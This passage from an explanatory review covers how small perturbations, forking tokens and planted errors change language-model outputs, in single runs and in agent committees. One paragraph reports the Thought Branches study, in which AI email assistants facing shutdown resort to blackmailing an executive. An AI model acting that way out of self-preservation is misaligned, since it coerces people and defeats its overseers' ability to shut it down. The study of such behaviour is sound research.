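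Jaca and colleagues also offer some indirect evidence of chaos. They marked the times when a run's hidden state came close to an earlier one, and found many short stretches in which the run followed its earlier path before leaving it. Chaotic systems produce this pattern, but random ones can too, so it can't be used to tell chaos from noise. Farid measured it in text that GPT-2 had generated by random sampling at a temperature of 0.9, and about 32% of the close returns in a typical run belonged to such stretches.

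### A continuous version of the loop

In the continuous loop that Jones studied, the model reads a fixed prompt followed by a single vector x, and the output is the average of the possible next tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If "tea" has a probability of 60% and "coffee" 40%, the result is 60% of the vector for "tea" plus 40% of the vector for "coffee". This average, called a soft token, replaces x, and the loop starts again:

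F(x) = Σ p(v) e(v),

where e(v) is the vector for token v. The derivative of this map determines how much a small difference grows in one step:

DF = (1/T) × Cov(e) × J.

J is the network's Jacobian, which relates a change in x to the resulting change in the final hidden state. Cov(e) is the covariance of the token vectors under the current probabilities, and it is large when probability is spread over tokens with very different vectors. (This is the formula for models that use the same vectors for input and output. Other models need a slightly different covariance.)

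With only two candidate tokens, the effect of temperature outside the network is proportional to p(1 − p)/T, where p is the probability of one token and T is the temperature. For a logit margin of 1, this is about 0.0005 at a temperature of 0.1, 0.20 at 1, and 0.025 at 10. The average barely changes at low temperatures because one token has almost all the probability, and at high temperatures because dividing by T leaves the scores with little effect. Differences therefore grow most easily at intermediate temperatures, though near a tie low temperatures can also amplify them. In four long tests without steering, Jones found chaos only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9.

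To estimate the Lyapunov exponent, Jones started a second copy of the loop one millionth away from the first, reset it to that distance after every step and averaged the growth. Jones counted a setting as chaotic if the exponent was above 0.001 and the loop had no cycle of 32 steps or fewer. In one scan of Qwen2.5-0.5B over temperature and steering strength, 30% of settings met both conditions. Jones ran 192 of these for 100,000 steps, and 143 did not settle into a cycle. At other settings, the loop repeated short texts such as "is it is it".

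The transition to chaos also matched established theory. As Jones changed the steering strength, a three-step cycle became a six-step cycle, then a 12-step one, and so on. Each doubling required a smaller change in steering strength than the last, and the ratio between successive changes approached 4.6688. The theoretical value for a broad class of chaotic systems is 4.6692.

Jones found both periodic and chaotic behaviour in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Changing the temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of the 14 dense models tested, which use all their weights for every token. With steering, about 21% of the settings in a scan of Llama-3.3-70B were chaotic, while Qwen2.5-72B had six confirmed chaotic settings out of 1,024. The meaning of the steering vector made little difference. In one scan of the 0.5B model, a vector for philosophical text made 6.8% of settings chaotic,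 and three random vectors of the same length made between 7.6% and 12.5% chaotic.

Rounding errors grow in chaotic loops but usually stay small in periodic ones. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice each in a 64-bit format, changing only how the GPU grouped them into batches. In 190 of the chaotic loops, the two runs moved more than 1% apart, at about the step that the loops' exponents predicted. In 182 of the periodic loops, the runs stayed within 1% of each other for all 1,500 steps. The most probable tokens eventually differed in 173 chaotic loops and seven periodic ones. When Jones kept the calculations in the same order, every pair of runs was identical to the last bit.

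This contrast requires high precision. In BF16, the runs separated within a step or two at almost every setting, including the periodic ones.

### Chaos behind a repeating text

Even when the loop is chaotic, the text need not change. In one case, the most probable tokens followed the same seven-token cycle, a nonsensical sequence that includes "Yes" and "heels", for all 2,000 steps that Jones measured. Yet the Lyapunov exponent was 0.091 per step. At that rate, an error of 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the rounding error of a 64-bit number, grows to order one in

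ln(10¹⁶)/0.091 ≈ 405 steps.

In practice the growth stops earlier, because the states fall into seven small groups, one for each position in the cycle. Within a group, the states move chaotically but the most probable token never changes. At the last position, for example, the most probable token was always a double line break, and its probability varied between 23.5% and 25.4% without ever settling into a pattern.

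Along one range of temperatures, Jones found 182 chaotic settings. In 65 of them the text repeated exactly, so anyone reading only the text would have concluded that the loop was periodic. The reverse can happen in ordinary greedy decoding, where texts can separate even though the hidden difference had not grown beforehand.

### Why these results don't carry over directly

Jones's exponents don't apply to ordinary generation, because it feeds back one chosen token and keeps the whole context. The short window probably doesn't cause the loop's chaos, since Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at more of the tested temperatures when its window held the last 8 or 16 soft tokens than when it held only one. But replacing the average with a single chosen token removes the smooth feedback that the exponent depends on.

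Jones also tested whether chaos in the continuous loop predicts the accuracy of ordinary sampled answers. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B's sampled answers were 7.1 percentage points less accurate for prompts whose continuous loop was chaotic. The gap disappeared once Jones adjusted for problem difficulty.

Another test used Soft Thinking, an existing method that feeds averaged tokens back into a growing context. Changing the batch size altered 21% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 256 school maths problems, compared with 2.3% under ordinary greedy decoding. Most of this instability probably didn't come from averaging, because 17.6% of answers still changed when Jones fed back only the most probable token within the same procedure. The model also answered at most 30% of the problems correctly with this procedure, compared with 89% under ordinary decoding.

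A modified loop can also introduce behaviour of its own. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) arranged tokens in a ring and had a model repeatedly replace each token based on its neighbours. Zúñiga ran two rings that differed in one token, using the same random numbers for both, and calculated a Lyapunov exponent from the growth in the number of differing tokens. Changing the temperature and the number of neighbours moved this exponent between 0.12 and 0.80, while its spread across ten models was only 0.05. But the exponent rose from slightly below zero to about 0.18 during the training of one model, so it didn't depend only on the set-up.

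In ordinary generation, by contrast, a token that Vera Zúñiga changed stayed different in all 96 trials. This doesn't show whether the perturbation grew, because a model never rewrites tokens it has already produced.

### The exponent of ordinary generation

Farid writes that the exponent for ordinary generation "has not been measured for language models", but the paper's overview table lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and Jones. These statements are compatible because Jaca and colleagues measured divergence but could not obtain a reliable exponent, and Jones obtained exponents for a different loop.

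Farid lists this as an open problem and asks how many directions expand during a single pass and during a whole generation. As a first test, Farid proposes applying QR-based algorithms to models the size of GPT-2. These algorithms track several small perturbations at once, using the system's derivative to update them. After each step they make the perturbations perpendicular again, because otherwise they would all turn towards the fastest-growing direction. The average growth of each perturbation then gives one exponent.

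Jones applied this kind of method to three chaotic settings of the continuous loop and followed four perturbations in each. One direction expanded at a rate of 0.11 to 0.42 per step, and the other three contracted strongly.

It is less clear what to differentiate in ordinary generation. A small enough change doesn't alter the greedy choice, so the derivative is zero, except at an exact tie, where it doesn't exist. Researchers could hold the text fixed and differentiate the hidden states, but this leaves out the feedback through new tokens. Replacing tokens with averages restores a useful derivative but turns generation into Jones's loop.

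A more informative test may be to vary the perturbation's size over many orders of magnitude, using high-precision arithmetic, and measure how the time to first divergence changes. If each tenfold reduction delayed divergence by a fixed number of tokens, that would be good evidence of exponential growth. If each reduction made the typical time about ten times longer, near-ties between likely next tokens would be the better explanation.

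On current evidence, ordinary generation is chaotic only in the loose sense that a tiny change can lead to completely different wording. The evidence for strict chaos comes from Jones's continuous loop, where the exponents are only estimates from finite runs.

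## When a different word leads to a different answer

To test whether a word affects the answer, researchers run the model many times from that point and count the answers. The shares of continuations that end in each answer form the outcome distribution.

Suppose a model is advising someone whether to repair or replace a washing machine, and 60 of 100 continuations from the current point recommend repair. If the next word could be "But" or "However", and the split is 60/40 after either one, the choice changes only the wording. But suppose the model has written "The machine is" and is equally likely to continue with "only six years old" or "already six years old", and 90 of 100 continuations recommend repair after "only", compared with 30 of 100 after "already". The word after "The machine is" is then a forking token, meaning that replacing it with another probable token strongly changes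 the distribution of final outcomes.

The figures after "only" and "already" must average 60 because an exact forecast of the final outcome is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value (*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, 2026). A token can therefore make repair more likely only if the alternatives make it less likely on average.

The answer is fixed by the end of the text, so a run that starts at 60/40 must move to 100/0 or 0/100. It can do this in a few large jumps or in many small steps. If the probability of an answer starts at p, the squared changes along a run add up to p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.24 here. The choice between "only" and "already" moves the probability by 0.3 and contributes 0.09 to this sum, as much as 900 tokens that each move it by one percentage point.

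### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues developed a method for finding these jumps and applied it to GPT-3.5 in 2024:

1. The model writes one answer, the base path, usually by greedy decoding.
2. At each position, the researchers list up to ten of the most probable tokens, leaving out any with a probability below 5%.
3. They put each of these tokens in that position and sample 30 continuations.
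4. A second model extracts the final answer from each continuation. This gives an outcome distribution for each token, and a weighted average of these gives one for the position.
5. They measure how far each position's distribution is from the one at the start, and test for sudden changes.

The distance between two outcome distributions o and o′ is

d = √( Σ (o(a) − o′(a))² ),

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. To detect sudden changes, a statistical model divides the sequence of distances into segments and fits a straight line to each. The researchers accepted that a path had a change point if this was more than nine times as probable as having none.

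This test covers only the path the model took. The researchers also estimated the survival rate, which is the probability that a sampled run avoids every fork leading off that path. Let h(t) be the total probability, at position t, of alternatives whose outcome distribution is more than 0.6 away from that of the base token. "Only" and "already", for example, are 0.85 apart. In its standard form, the survival rate is the product of 1 − h(t) over all the tokens, like the earlier formula for how long two sampled runs agree. If h is 0.8% at each of 200 tokens, the survival rate is about 20%.

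| Task | Answers with a change point | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (track whether a coin is heads up) | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter (join the last letters of four names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice maths) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k (school maths) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
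| StoryCloze (write a story with one of two endings) | 7% | 0.27 |

On average across the tasks, about 29% of answers had at least one change point. CoinFlip had none, yet its survival rate was only 0.20. Its outcome was stable along the base path, but many positions had a small chance of producing a token that would have led to a different outcome, and these chances added up.

Some forks came where one would expect them. For one HotpotQA question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable outcome until token 34, where the model had to name an actress born on a certain date. It wrote "Mia", and nearly all continuations from there ended in the wrong answer, Mia Sara. The probability of that answer rose from about 40% at the first token to close to 100% at the last, so the model's confidence at the end did not reflect how uncertain the outcome had been.

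Other forks came at punctuation. In a school maths problem, the most probable answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by" instead. Both were wrong, and the correct answer, 21, had been the most probable at the start but disappeared partway through.

Punctuation can change the answer by ending a phrase before the model mentions something relevant. In an example from *The Direction of Ignorance*, the model left the birthday host out of its calculation when a comma followed "There are 4 friends", but included the host when "invited" replaced the comma.

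The method may exaggerate some of these differences. The researchers weighted each continuation by its probability, but sampling already produces probable continuations more often. Weighting them again could let a few of the 30 dominate the result. The analysis also used about a million tokens per answer, so it covered one model and about 30 questions per task.

### Turning points in a chain of thought

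Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, which makes resampling at every token impractical. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled whole sentences instead. They chose ten hard maths problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. For every sentence, they compared 100 continuations that kept it with 100 that started just before it, leaving out those where the replacement had a similar meaning. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

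D = Σ p(a) ln( p(a)/q(a) ),

where p(a) is the share of continuations with answer a when the sentence is replaced, and q(a) is the share when it is kept. For "already" in place of "only", D is about 1.03. For "But" in place of "However", it is zero.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, such as those beginning with "Wait", affected the answer most. The researchers call influential sentences thought anchors. Calculations were the most common kind of sentence but had less influence, probably because an earlier plan had already made them likely. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller model, but it identified anchors by how strongly later sentences attended to them, which doesn't establish that the anchors affected the answer.

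One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four binary digits for each of the five digits, making 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the leading digit needs only three and the answer is 19. The share of correct continuations fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model set out to convert the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, missed this turning point because the model had not yet done the conversion.

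Deleting an important sentence may have little effect if the model soon writes something similar. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the sentence's content stayed out of the rest of the text. They tested four reasoning models in a scenario where an AI email assistant learns that the executive about to shut it down is having an affair. Starting from runs that ended in blackmail, they found that sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove and that removing them hardly changed the decision (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). If two outcomes were about equally likely, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Planning sentences tended to reappear after removal, but keeping them out had a larger effect.

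The effect of a replacement sentence also depended on its source. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, and similar sentences from other runs, barely changed the rate of blackmail. But some kinds of sentences that the model itself had produced at that point eliminated blackmail. Experiments that use edits a model would be unlikely to write may therefore underestimate how much its choices matter.

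Macar and colleagues also found outcomes that changed in many small steps. They gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions, each with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each question, they took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it off after each sentence in turn and had the model continue without the hint. The more of the chain of thought they kept, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Part of the reason may be that models given a hint wrote "Wait" 30% less often.

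*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) found both turning points and a long settled stretch in one solution to a competition maths problem by a newer model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. The study sampled 16 continuations from each of 128 line breaks in the solution. The estimated chance of a correct answer changed by at least 25 percentage points at eight of these line breaks. In the settled stretch, every sampled continuation was correct. Uncertainty about the next token was a poor guide to the turning points. Six of the ten places chosen by this measure were in the settled stretch, where there can still be several likely ways to phrase a step after its result is settled.

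Some of the eight turning points are probably noise. With 16 continuations at each line break, two neighbouring estimates would differ by 25 points or more about one time in five even if the true chance stayed at 50%. Eight real changes of that size would also add at least 0.5 to the sum of squared changes, whose average across runs can't exceed 0.25.

Passing a turning point also rarely leads a model to an answer it could not have reached by starting again. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compares continuing from points in a chain of thought with fresh attempts that use the same total computation. Continuing had an advantage that fresh attempts could not match in only one of 178 cases. A bad turn can still ruin a single run, but this result suggests that the difficulty of the problem usually matters more than the path taken. About a third of the points with uncertain outcomes stayed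 uncertain after eight attempts, with success rates of 0.3 to 0.6.

Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) offer indirect evidence in *Fork-Think with Confidence* that the opening of a solution often doesn't determine the answer. They had three reasoning models write up to 2,048 tokens greedily, then sampled 32 continuations from the token where the model was least confident and took a majority vote. For Qwen3-8B, this gave 81.8% accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 80.1% for 32 attempts from the beginning. If the shared opening had often committed the model to a wrong answer, the vote should have been less accurate.

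In newer models, as in GPT-3.5, a few choices can therefore change the outcome. It is unclear whether this happens more or less often than in GPT-3.5, because the newer experiments mostly resample sentences or lines, and Bogdan and colleagues deliberately chose problems with uncertain outcomes.

### Committees that discuss a decision

When several copies of a model discuss a question, one copy's words become part of the others' input. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) tested committees of five such agents on 12 policy scenarios, each with three options. In each of 20 rounds, every agent read recent arguments, wrote its own and gave numerical preferences for the options.

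The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with greedy decoding and deterministic software, so exact reruns were identical. The researchers then prepared 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten paraphrases and nine with different formatting. They checked by hand that all versions kept the same facts and options. For each version, they averaged the five agents' preferences in every round, and measured the average distance between versions:

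D(t) = average of ‖pᵢ(t) − pⱼ(t)‖ over all pairs of versions i and j,

where pᵢ(t) lists the committee's average preferences in round t. Preferences of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), for example, are 0.14 apart. Two committees that are certain of different options are 1.41 apart, the maximum.

The distance grew in almost all scenarios, and the final decision often changed. Fragility here is one minus the share of versions that reach the most common decision, so a fragility of 0.6 means that 40% of versions reach it. Paraphrasing caused some fragility even when the agents judged once without discussion, and discussion often increased it, though not in every scenario.

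The researchers also ran committees of commercial models at temperature 0, repeating the same prompt without any changes. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of D(t) from round 3 to round 20, so a positive slope means that the runs separate. For one health policy scenario, the slopes were:

| Committee | Slope per round | Implied growth, rounds 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
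| One model, assigned roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Different models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Different models, assigned roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

The slope resembles a Lyapunov exponent, but growth by a factor of 1.5 or 2.5 could as easily be linear as exponential. Shimao and colleagues present it as a practical index of instability and don't claim to have shown chaos or that all committees are unstable. Letting agents see only the last three arguments instead of 15 reduced the slope in all four scenarios tested, which suggests that differences grow partly because agents keep reusing earlier arguments.

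In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) traced how a change at one token spreads through such a committee. After confirming that they could reproduce a discussion exactly, they changed the hidden state in a late layer while the model was choosing a single token, and checked whether any of the next ten tokens differed. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 tests (11.8%) where the logit margin was small, and in none of the 2,560 tests where it was large.

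Pushing the hidden state in the direction that reduced the margin changed the text in 43.3% of cases, compared with 2.5% for the opposite direction. The main experiment tested only ten low-margin tokens and five high-margin ones in the discussion. The strongest pushes were as large as the hidden state. Without the two largest push sizes, the text changed in 142 of 3,840 low-margin tests (3.7%).

The committee then continued to round 20 from 15 of the changed texts. The wording stayed different in all 15, but only four changed a preference or decision, and three changed the final decision. Smaller shifts were probably more common, since the median difference in numerical preferences was above zero.

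A changed token can therefore alter everything the agents write afterwards without altering the vote. The researchers selected these cases and did not intend the changes to imitate rounding errors, so three out of 15 is not an estimate of how often votes change in practice. They used one 7-billion-parameter model and one scenario for this part. They did not compare the committee with a single model writing alone, so the experiment can't show whether discussion among agents makes the effect of a changed token larger.

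### Early choices in parallel worlds

Agents can also influence one another without exchanging any text. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The agents were copies of one model given different ages, countries and musical tastes.

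For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 separate "worlds", all starting with no recommendations. In one world, 1,440 agents chose independently. In the other 16, each with 720 agents, every agent saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Eight of these worlds listed the songs in random order (weak influence), and eight listed the most recommended first (strong influence).

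To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared each song's share of recommendations between pairs of worlds and averaged the differences. The average was close to zero when agents chose independently, but much higher when they saw the counts. With the counts visible, different songs became popular in different worlds, even though the model and the songs were the same.

They then tested whether the first 30 agents in a world predicted what the later agents would recommend, and compared this with how well a song's share in the independent world matched its share under influence. The figures are correlations, averaged over models:

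| Group | First 30, weak influence | Independent world, weak influence | First 30, strong influence | Independent world, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Other models | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| People in Music Lab | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the songs that happened to be popular among the first 30 agents (4% of the total) largely decided the ranking. Those agents' choices predicted the later shares almost perfectly (0.998), while the independent choices hardly predicted them at all (0.118), so shared taste can't explain why early and late agents agreed. GPT-5 was much less extreme, at 0.889 and 0.815.

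Early differences partly faded among people. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds with visible counts, popularity matched independent preferences more closely in the second half than in the first. Among the models, the average change in this match was close to zero under strong influence. The different tasks may partly explain the contrast, since people listened to recordings and chose what to download, while the agents read lyrics. A correction might also have come later, as each world had only 720 agents.

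Models with higher scores on a general benchmark diverged less from the choices they made independently. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 across the 13 models.

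## Whether early mistakes compound or get corrected

A token that changes the answer may be a reasonable choice or a mistake. After a mistake, the model can build on it, ignore it or correct it. According to one well-known argument, mistakes pile up until long outputs are almost certain to be wrong. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace its familiar form to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The argument assumes that every token has the same probability e of being wrong, that errors are independent, and that one error ruins the output because the model never repairs it. The probability that all n tokens are right is then

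(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.001 and n = 10,000, roughly the length of a long chain of thought, this is about 0.005%. The arithmetic is correct, so the argument depends on whether its assumptions hold.

### Which errors matter

Arbuzov and colleagues reject the idea that all tokens matter equally. Some tokens, which they call key tokens, depend on distant context or general knowledge, such as a factual claim or a "not". Grammar and the nearby text largely determine the others. (A forking token is different, because its definition rests on its effect on the outcome.) If k tokens are key, the probability of a correct output is about

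(1 − e₁)ᵏ × (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e₁ is the error rate of key tokens and e₂ is the much lower rate of serious errors in the rest. If only 100 of the 10,000 tokens are key, they err at a rate of 0.001, and the others never err, the output is correct about 90% of the time.

This figure would drop to about 34% if the other 9,900 tokens had serious errors at a rate of just one in 10,000. Concentrating the same expected number of errors on fewer tokens wouldn't raise it, just as concentrating the differences hardly changes how long two sampled runs agree. The two-rate model gives a higher figure only because it assumes that most token errors, such as a slightly odd synonym, are harmless.

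How quickly reliability falls depends on how k, the number of key tokens, grows with the length of the text. If even a long answer rests on a fixed number of decisions, k stops growing and the probability of success stops falling. But the main evidence for key tokens is a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share stayed constant as the text grew, the example would have 900 key tokens and a 41% chance of success, and the decay would still be exponential, though about 11 times slower. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

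### Errors that aren't independent

Correlated errors can make error-free runs more common. Suppose one run in 100 gets a tenth of its tokens wrong and the other 99 make no errors. The average error rate is 0.001, but 99% of outputs are correct.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the formula for independent errors fitted real results poorly. They tested three reasoning models on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, with about 200,000 prompts in total. They propose that small errors in attention add up across the context and produce a wrong token once they cross a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable parameters, a noise level r and the number q of directions in which errors can plausibly occur. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c simplifies to

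a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Independent errors that gave 63% at length 100 would give 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. Correlation therefore raises accuracy on short tasks here but makes it fall faster afterwards. On very long tasks, the accuracy predicted by the threshold formula falls as a power of the length, which is slower than with independent errors. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case.

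### What repair changes

The assumption that models never repair an error matters most. Suppose instead that a run that is on track goes wrong with probability e at each token, and one that has gone wrong recovers with probability ρ. In the long run, the share of time it spends on track is

ρ / (e + ρ).

With illustrative rates of e = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01, this share is about 91%, however long the text gets. If recovery were a hundred times less likely, it would be about 9%. An output can therefore contain many errors and still end correctly if the model usually corrects them faster than it makes them.

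Agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, recover from many of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 1,202 errors in OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, and 201 errors in web tasks. Without help, the agents recovered from 54.8% of the desktop errors and 32.8% of the web errors, typically within two steps. Their mistakes may be easier to notice than those in a chain of thought because actions often have visible results, such as the wrong window opening. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate was 20.6 percentage points higher than that of the older Claude 3.7.

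### Exposure bias

Concern about compounding errors is older than today's large language models. During training, a language model predicts each word of a text from the real words before it, but during generation it continues its own text. Exposure bias is the idea that this mismatch causes errors, which make the text less like the training data and so lead to more errors.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested whether early mistakes compound in a model trained on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue real passages and passages it had written. Starting from real passages improved automatic quality scores by only about 1%, and this gap did not widen as the passages grew from 20 to 60 tokens, as would be expected if errors compounded. Passages of 80 or 100 tokens gave similar results. Human raters also saw little difference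 in quality, at most 0.04 points on a five-point scale.

The researchers then shuffled the words of the real passages. This lowered the quality of the text that followed, but the effect faded as the model wrote more. They call this the model's self-recovery ability.

These tests measured how natural and varied the text was and how well it fitted what came before, but not whether it was true. A model that gives the wrong year for a battle can go on to write a fluent paragraph about its consequences without correcting the year. The study is good evidence that the quality of prose does not steadily decline over short passages, but it provides little evidence about long calculations.

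### A wrong step in a solution

To test whether models can still reach a correct *answer* after a mistake, researchers plant an error in a partial solution and let the model continue. How much harm the error appears to do depends a lot on what they compare the results with.

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, first looked at naturally occurring errors. They sampled 64 solutions to each of 60 competition maths problems and treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step. When the first step pointed to a wrong answer, the final answer was correct 40 percentage points less often. Hard problems make both the first step and the final answer more likely to be wrong, so this doesn't show that the first step caused the failure. Grouping problems by difficulty reduced this problem but didn't remove it, because each group still covered a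 wide range of difficulty.

They then took the model's own correct conclusion, removed the sentences that stated the answer outright, and inserted the rest as the first step of a new solution. In a second version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 where it still appeared. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 94.8% of the time with the correct version and 28.5% with the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. But the correct version contained nearly everything needed to solve the problem, so this experiment compares a very helpful start with a misleading one.

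Their third test has a fairer baseline, which is each model's accuracy when it starts from the question alone. They collected 53 problems, each with a wrong first step that two DeepSeek models had failed to overcome, and measured how much accuracy eight models lost by starting from that step. Most lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points, and the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing. A wrong start was therefore much less harmful than the earlier figures suggest, even though the researchers had selected starts that were hard to recover from. But the problems were also hard, so the models had less accuracy to lose.

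### Training, authorship and the type of error

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested seven models on easier problems. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model introduced an error, and the first model continued as if it had written the error itself. In a second condition, all the models continued from altered starts that a different model had written. These are the shares of school maths problems (GSM8K) that five of the models solved:

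| Model | No planted error | Error in its own start | Error in another model's start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

Silver and colleagues emphasise that every model corrected some errors without being asked. In one problem, a worker earned 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime, and the planted error changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated with 1.5, then wrote "However, the problem states she receives 1.2 times her regular rate" and continued correctly. But apart from DeepSeek-R1, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points when the start of their own solution contained an error, so they still failed more often than not.

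QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, trained to check and revise their work. QwQ did so much less reliably when the start of the text was in another model's style, apparently because that style didn't trigger its usual checking. Text from another source can also have less influence, as in the blackmail scenario described earlier, where handwritten sentences had much less effect than sentences the model had produced itself.

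Training on planted errors might improve recovery, but the evidence is weak. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-4B by rewarding correct final answers, one on ordinary maths problems and the other on a mixture that included flawed first steps. Both versions solved 41% of ordinary test problems. When the solution began with a flawed step, the model trained on the mixture solved 24%, the one trained on ordinary problems 19%, and the untrained one 20%. Each figure comes from 100 problems and has a standard error of about four points, so the differences between the three models could easily be chance. The trained models' drop from about 40% on ordinary problems to about 20% after a flawed step is too large to be explained by chance.

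The type of error matters too. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models partial solutions to school maths problems and altered them in five ways:

| Change to the partial solution | Average loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrong result in a calculation | 18.0 |
| Different unit, such as seconds for minutes | 8.6 |
| False claim about what the problem's author thinks | 2.8 |
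| Missing steps | 2.2 |
| Irrelevant extra material | 0.4 |

Wrong calculations were by far the most harmful for small models. Accuracy dropped from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B and from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B. It dropped only from 99% to 92% for GPT-5.2 and did not drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one problem, the altered solution gave 42 + 14 as 54, and GPT-4o mini halved 54 to get the wrong answer. In another, Gemini 3 Flash labeled the inserted number a typo and recalculated it.

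The loss from changed units is harder to interpret. The altered solutions were still mathematically valid, and many questions didn't specify a unit, so some of the answers marked as wrong may have been reasonable.

### Easy and difficult problems

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, separated three outcomes. After a planted error, a model may silently bypass it and reach the right answer, explicitly correct it, or propagate it to a wrong answer. They took solutions that the model had originally got right, altered one step, removed everything after it, and let the model continue. Most of their tests used Gemma-2-9B, on three sets of problems:

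| Problems | Accuracy without planted errors | Bypassed | Corrected | Propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On easy problems, the model mostly didn't need the altered step. It could work out the answer another way, so the error had no effect. On harder problems, the model depended more on what it had written, and the error was more likely to affect the answer.

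Jia and Mu also compared the same kind of error across tasks, because the easy problems had numerical errors while the others mostly had false statements. Numerical errors propagated in 3.9% of cases on school maths and 64.5% on long arithmetic expressions. Changing the size of the numerical error changed these rates by at most four percentage points. The kind of error still mattered on the long arithmetic, where false statements propagated in only 18.6% of cases.

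Errors planted a quarter of the way through a solution propagated in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for errors planted three quarters of the way through. This is partly because more steps follow an early error and can use the wrong result.

The distinction between bypassing and correcting an error is unreliable. Another model classified the outcomes, and changing its instructions moved the share of correct answers labelled as bypasses from 4% to 89%. The propagation rate is more reliable but probably too high on the hardest tasks. In a random sample, human reviewers found propagation in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. They found it in 15% of MMLU cases and in none of the school maths cases, so propagation was still more common on harder tasks.

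Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate and propagated more errors on all three sets, including 65.5% of errors on BIG-Bench Hard. A DeepSeek reasoning model of similar size propagated only 16.8% of them, even though it solved far fewer of the benchmark's problems to begin with. Training for self-correction can therefore make a model more robust to planted errors without making it better at the task.

### Why similar tests disagree

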